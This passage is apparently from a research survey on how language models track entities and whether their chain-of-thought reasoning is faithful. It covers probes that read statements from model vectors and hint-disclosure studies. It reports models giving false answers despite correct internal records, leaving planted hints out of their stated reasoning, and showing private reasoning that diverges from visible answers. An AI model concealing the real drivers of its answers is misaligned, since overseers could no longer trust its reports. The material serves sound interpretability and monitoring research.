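*StoryBench* (2025) also found that models in interactive stories made decisions that contradicted earlier events, even when the relevant facts were in the prompt. Some of these errors could come from weak recall of facts in the middle of the context or from poor reasoning about what the facts imply.

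A contradiction in the middle of a story doesn't show that the model recalls the middle of its context poorly, either. When the model writes a sentence 38 per cent of the way through, that sentence is at the end of its context, because the rest of the story doesn't exist yet. The test of recall is where the original fact is at that moment. On the average figures for memory errors, the fact is 22 per cent of the way through the finished story, which is a little past the middle of what the model has written so far. But a randomly chosen earlier sentence would also be near the middle on average, so the fact's position doesn't indicate a special weakness there.

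The wrong values would reveal more about the cause of an error. If the model gives Dorian Kael's eye colour, it may have confused the two characters, as we would expect from the blurred order signal in long lists. If it gives him a colour that belongs to nobody, a mix-up is less likely. Researchers could sort the errors in existing stories this way without examining a model's internals.

To establish the cause, researchers would need an open model, such as either of the Qwen3 models from the entropy measurements. They could run it on its own story up to the wrong word and check whether it still gave the right word a higher probability than the wrong one. If it didn't, they could replace the vectors at Dorian's original description with those from a version of the story in which the model answers correctly, and check whether it then describes his eyes as blue again.

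## Does tracking entities correctly make step-by-step reasoning faithful?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. When a model does this for a question about Mirel's lantern, the written reasoning can contradict the story. It may also have had little effect on the answer.

Reasoning is *faithful to the context* if it agrees with what the text has established, and *faithful to the computation* if it agrees with the process that produced the answer. The two reasoning chains below are about the trade at the ferry, and each has only one of these properties. In the first, the user has added that a friend thinks Mirel's lantern is red, and the model would have answered with whatever colour the friend named.

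| | First chain | Second chain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Mirel has the blue lantern and Tovan the red one. | Mirel has the red lantern and Tovan the blue one. |
| Change | They trade. | They trade. |
| Answer | Mirel's lantern is red. | Mirel's lantern is blue. |
| What determined the answer | the friend's opinion | the written steps |
| Faithful to the context | yes | no |
| Faithful to the computation | no | yes |

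The first chain matches the story throughout, but if the friend had suggested blue, the model would have answered "blue" and written different steps. The second chain starts with the colours swapped, but the model worked from that line, and correcting it would change the answer to "red".

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a high standard for the second kind of faithfulness, requiring among other things that the conclusion depend causally on the written steps and that the steps state every critical cause. By that standard, the second chain is faithful only from its first line onwards, because it doesn't explain why the model swapped the colours.

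### How one wrong entity spreads

Suppose the story adds that Mirel lives at the mill, which Brin owns, and that Tovan lives at the inn, which Oska owns. The model is then asked who owns the home of the person with the red lantern. The correct chain goes from Mirel to the mill to Brin. A model that fails to track the trade starts with Tovan instead and goes to the inn and then Oska. Its later steps are true statements about Tovan and the inn, so checking those steps against the story would not reveal the error.

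Longer chains also give a model more chances to pick the wrong entity. If it does so at step i with probability pᵢ, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one error in k steps is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

*Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents* (2026) calculates that a three-step chain with a 30 per cent error rate per step goes wrong about 66 per cent of the time. It also notes that later steps rarely correct the error and often build a consistent account around the wrong entity.

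Such errors matter more when a model acts on its conclusions. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) reports that the models it tested never chose the wrong tool but sometimes acted on the wrong entity, for example by emailing the wrong Alex.

An early mistake can also make new mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is about

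H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If accuracy per step were constant, a model would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error at 99 per cent accuracy, and 693 steps at 99.9 per cent. But the models' accuracy was not constant. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, yet fewer than half of its runs were still error-free after 15 turns.

To find out why, the experimenters replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so an earlier wrong total did not count against the model again. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect after a correct history, got worse after a faulty one.

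Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason in writing. In a story, the equivalent would be to reread the original description instead of relying on the latest mention, which might have kept the bishop's wrong name from being repeated throughout Luna's novel. However, a running total is simpler to track than a cast of characters, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with bindings.

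### Written steps as memory

Written steps can spread an error, but they also make correct tracking easier. A model that writes "Mirel now has the red lantern" has to work out the result of the trade before any question is asked. Later, it can look up the stated property, which is much easier than applying a change.

The gain from written reasoning can be large. Without it, none of the larger models that Sinha and colleagues tested could reliably add more than six numbers in one turn. With it, DeepSeek-R1 could add over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. These are all 2025 models, so the figures don't show the current limit.

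Tang and colleagues suggested that writing out steps may also help with entities because the fading signal at a box's number then has to last over a shorter distance, but they did not test this directly. This explanation fits cases where an object is put into a box better than cases where one is removed, because the removal tag stays fairly stable.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that distance matters. It studies models that misreport a value they have just worked out, often by giving a more recent one. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong value, a probe could still read the right one from its last layer 74 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent by chance. At one long distance, the model got none of 400 answers right, but it got 399 right when the experimenters restated the correct binding near the question. This shows how much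 a correct note helps, but it doesn't test whether the model would write one itself.

Ravulapalli and colleagues used a probe to read a binding from the model's own vectors, without knowing the right answer, and wrote it into the prompt as a note just before the question. These notes raised accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points across six models, while notes in the same format with a wrong binding lowered it by 10. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B improved from 28 to 69 per cent, although pushing its vectors towards the probe's answer had barely helped. One model that was already 94 per cent accurate got slightly worse.

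Such a note had little to recover when a later instruction had overwritten the binding. On wrong answers in that version of the task, the probe did little better than picking one of the listed items at random. A follow-up, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), found that on a sample of errors from late in training, the final vector gave no clear advantage over the model's own scores for the candidate answers. The information may therefore be less hidden than the probe results imply.

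#### Reasoning tokens as variables

If written steps work as memory, the values in them should matter more than the words around them. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on long multiplication and on finding the best path through a grid of numbers. Without intermediate steps, the model began to struggle when both factors had three digits and failed completely on larger ones. With steps, it was nearly perfect, and it remained about as accurate when the steps contained only numbers and symbols. Storing each intermediate number in a single vector instead of as written digits worked about as well on multiplication.

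They then changed individual numbers in the steps. In one case, the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7, which equals 59,451. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, the model wrote 59,471, consistent with the altered digit. When multiplying by 1, however, the model copied the other factor and ignored an altered carry. Such shortcuts, which leave the written value unused, were the most common reason a change had no effect.

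Ordinary models ignore their notes too, as Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found. They collected questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Questions | Normal accuracy (%) | Wrong answers after an altered step (%) |
|---|---|---|
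| School mathematics | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| General knowledge | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9 | 40.9 |

The model nearly always reached the right answer on easy questions despite the altered step, usually without mentioning the error, but it often followed the altered step on hard ones. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the mathematics questions had altered numbers and the others had altered statements. But altered numbers led to wrong answers 64.5 per cent of the time on a harder set of arithmetic problems, so task difficulty seems to be the main cause. Errors spread less in a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

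Jia and Mu point out that their test covers only the link from the written steps to the answer. A model can follow its steps closely even if they don't describe the computation that produced them.

### Reading statements from a model's vectors

Researchers can check whether a model is faithful to the context by reading its internal record of the text, without relying on what it writes. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) did this with Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. A *propositional probe* extracts whole statements, such as "Greg lives in Italy", by decoding the content of two vectors and checking for evidence that the two belong together.

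For the text "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru", it works as follows:

1. A separate probe for each kind of word searches the vectors for names, countries, foods and occupations. It has one direction for each word, and reports the word whose direction has the largest dot product with the vector, or nothing if every product is below a threshold. Here it finds Greg, Laura, Italy and Peru.
2. For each property, the method calculates a *binding similarity* with every name. Italy might score 8 with Greg and 2 with Laura (these numbers are invented).
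3. It joins the property to the name with the highest score. Since Italy is a country, the statement is "Greg lives in Italy".

The second step builds on the account in which a vector is the sum of its content and a tag. Feng and Steinhardt's earlier method could measure the difference between two tags, but it didn't show how a name's tag corresponds to the matching property's tag. The new study first erased the binding by moving both names' tags to their midpoint and doing the same for the properties. The model could then only guess, giving the right answer a probability of about one half. The researchers then pushed one name's vector in a direction x and its property's vector in a direction y, and pushed the other pair in the opposite directions. If x and y match as tags, the model can again match each name with its property, and the probability of the right answer, F(x, y), goes up.

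Trying every pair of directions would take far too long. The researchers instead calculated the matrix of second derivatives

H = ∂²F / ∂x∂y

which shows how strongly each direction for names interacts with each direction for properties. They kept the 50 most important directions out of 5,120. The binding similarity of two vectors z₁ and z₂ is

d(z₁, z₂) = z₁ᵀ U S² Uᵀ z₂

where U contains the 50 directions and S their strengths. Exchanging only these 50 components between two names switched their properties. This also worked for a third person, although the researchers had found the directions using texts about two.

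#### How accurate the probes are

Each test text gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, six facts in all. The researchers trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on new template texts, on short stories that another model had written from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked Tulu directly about each fact.

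The table shows how often all six statements were right, and the average overlap between the list of statements and the correct list. The overlap is the number of statements in both lists divided by the number in either, so a list with one wrong country scores 5/7, or 0.71.

| Texts | All six right, probes (%) | All six right, asking (%) | Overlap, probes | Overlap, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
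| Templates | 97 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55 | 93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26 | 40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Most errors on the stories seem to come from recognising words rather than binding them. The probes found every name in 99 per cent of the stories, every country in 92, every occupation in 88 and every food in 85. If these errors were independent, the probes would find all four kinds of word in about 68 per cent of stories, which leaves only a modest further loss for binding. The binding directions are still essential. When Feng and colleagues replaced these directions with 50 random ones, the probes never got all six statements right.

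But the method has a serious limit for fiction. When a text had three people, the similarity scores no longer clearly separated the second from the third.

#### Right inside, wrong in the answer

The researchers then tried settings in which Tulu answers questions about the text wrongly. In one, the input included an instruction that pushed the model towards false answers. In another, further training had taught it to answer falsely about certain texts. The table compares the overlap for the probes with the overlap for the model's answers:

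| Setting | Probes | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading instruction, templates | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Misleading instruction, short stories | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Misleading instruction, Spanish stories | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Training to answer falsely | 0.68 | 0.00 |

The instruction hardly affected the probes. The training affected them somewhat. They got all six statements right in only 9 per cent of those texts, but most individual statements were still correct. Tulu evidently represented who lived where fairly accurately, even while giving answers that contradicted this.

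The last setting concerned gender stereotypes about occupations. The probes were less biased than the answers, but still biased. Feng and colleagues conclude that a stereotype can distort both the binding and how the model uses it. In the other two settings, something outside the story pushed the model to answer falsely, so those results don't show how often a model contradicts a correct record without such pressure.

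#### Work since 2024

Later work has tried to read richer statements from a model's vectors. Dai and colleagues propose using their grid of entities and relations, which covers several properties of the same kind, to monitor models. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) reads properties that change during a story. Its decoders include an explicit rule for updating relations, so part of their accuracy may come from that rule rather than the model's vectors. The paper warns that such results depend on the decoder's design and training.

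*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) looked for who does what to whom in a small part of a model's vectors that other researchers had linked to what the model can put into words. It found the concepts there but not their roles, so a monitor that reads only this part would respond similarly to "Mirel deceives Tovan" and "Tovan deceives Mirel". This doesn't conflict with the propositional probes, because their binding directions come from a search of the full vector.

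### Do models disclose what drove their answers?

To test whether a model's reasoning is faithful to its computation, experimenters need to know at least one cause of its answer. They usually plant a hint, such as a remark that the user favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint influenced its answer, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

An earlier study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The models mentioned hints about the user's opinion in only 54 per cent of cases.

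The exact rates depend on how researchers define a mention. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 13 percentage points apart. The rates also depend on which text researchers read. By a simple keyword count, about 87 per cent of the private reasoning acknowledged the hint, but only 29 per cent of the answers shown to the user did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured this gap for each model on the same questions and found that the private reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 20 per cent of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 95 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash.

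Planted hints are artificial, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, in a short program with two values named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the values "a" and "b". The usual meanings of the names apparently overrode what the program does with them, much as a familiar word can interfere with an invented kind.

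Most of the models ran without written reasoning. The reasoning models tested showed many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from the visible reasoning, and in some cases the reasoning was unfaithful. Tools that describe a model's internal vectors in words did not help another model predict the effect of an edit. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never that one led to the other.

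A model can also disclose a reason for departing from its source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models that had to stick to a source, and some outputs did not. On one group of sources, Claude dismissed the source as misinformation in 65 per cent of its reasoning chains before contradicting it in the output. When GPT-4o departed from a source, its reasoning mostly discussed how the document was organised and did not mention the departure. Both models were unfaithful to the context, but only Claude's reasoning gave any sign of why. A further experiment would be needed to establish whether the stated reason was the real cause.

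### Is correct binding necessary or sufficient?

A model can bind properties to the right entities and still give answers that are unfaithful to the context. Tulu's vectors contained the right statements while its answers were false, and Qwen2.5-3B often misreported a value that a probe could still read.

A model can get a single answer right by luck, without binding entities to their properties correctly. But to stay right however the names and colours are shuffled, it must connect each colour with the right person. This is still true when the model writes notes. To use the line "Mirel has the red lantern and Tovan the blue one", it must still match names to colours, though over a shorter distance and with no trade to apply. Reliable faithfulness to the context therefore requires some correct binding.

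Step-by-step reasoning can be faithful to the model's computation even when the binding is wrong, as the second chain at the start of this section illustrates. A model can mix up two characters and then accurately report how it reasoned from that mistake. Correct binding also doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A model could represent every entity in a question correctly and still not mention that it followed the user's opinion, though the hint experiments did not measure binding.

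Better tracking might make written steps less informative. If a model can get Mirel's colour directly from the story, it may rely less on its own notes, just as Gemma could ignore an altered step on easy questions. Jia and Mu did not test binding tasks, so this is an extrapolation. An experimenter could test it by having a model write the correct note about Mirel and then swapping the colours' tags in the original passage. If the answer changed, the model would be relying on the passage despite the note.

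Propositional probes alone can't show whether step-by-step reasoning is faithful. A probe that decodes "Mirel has the red lantern" can confirm that a written step matches the model's internal record, but the model may still have taken its answer from the friend.
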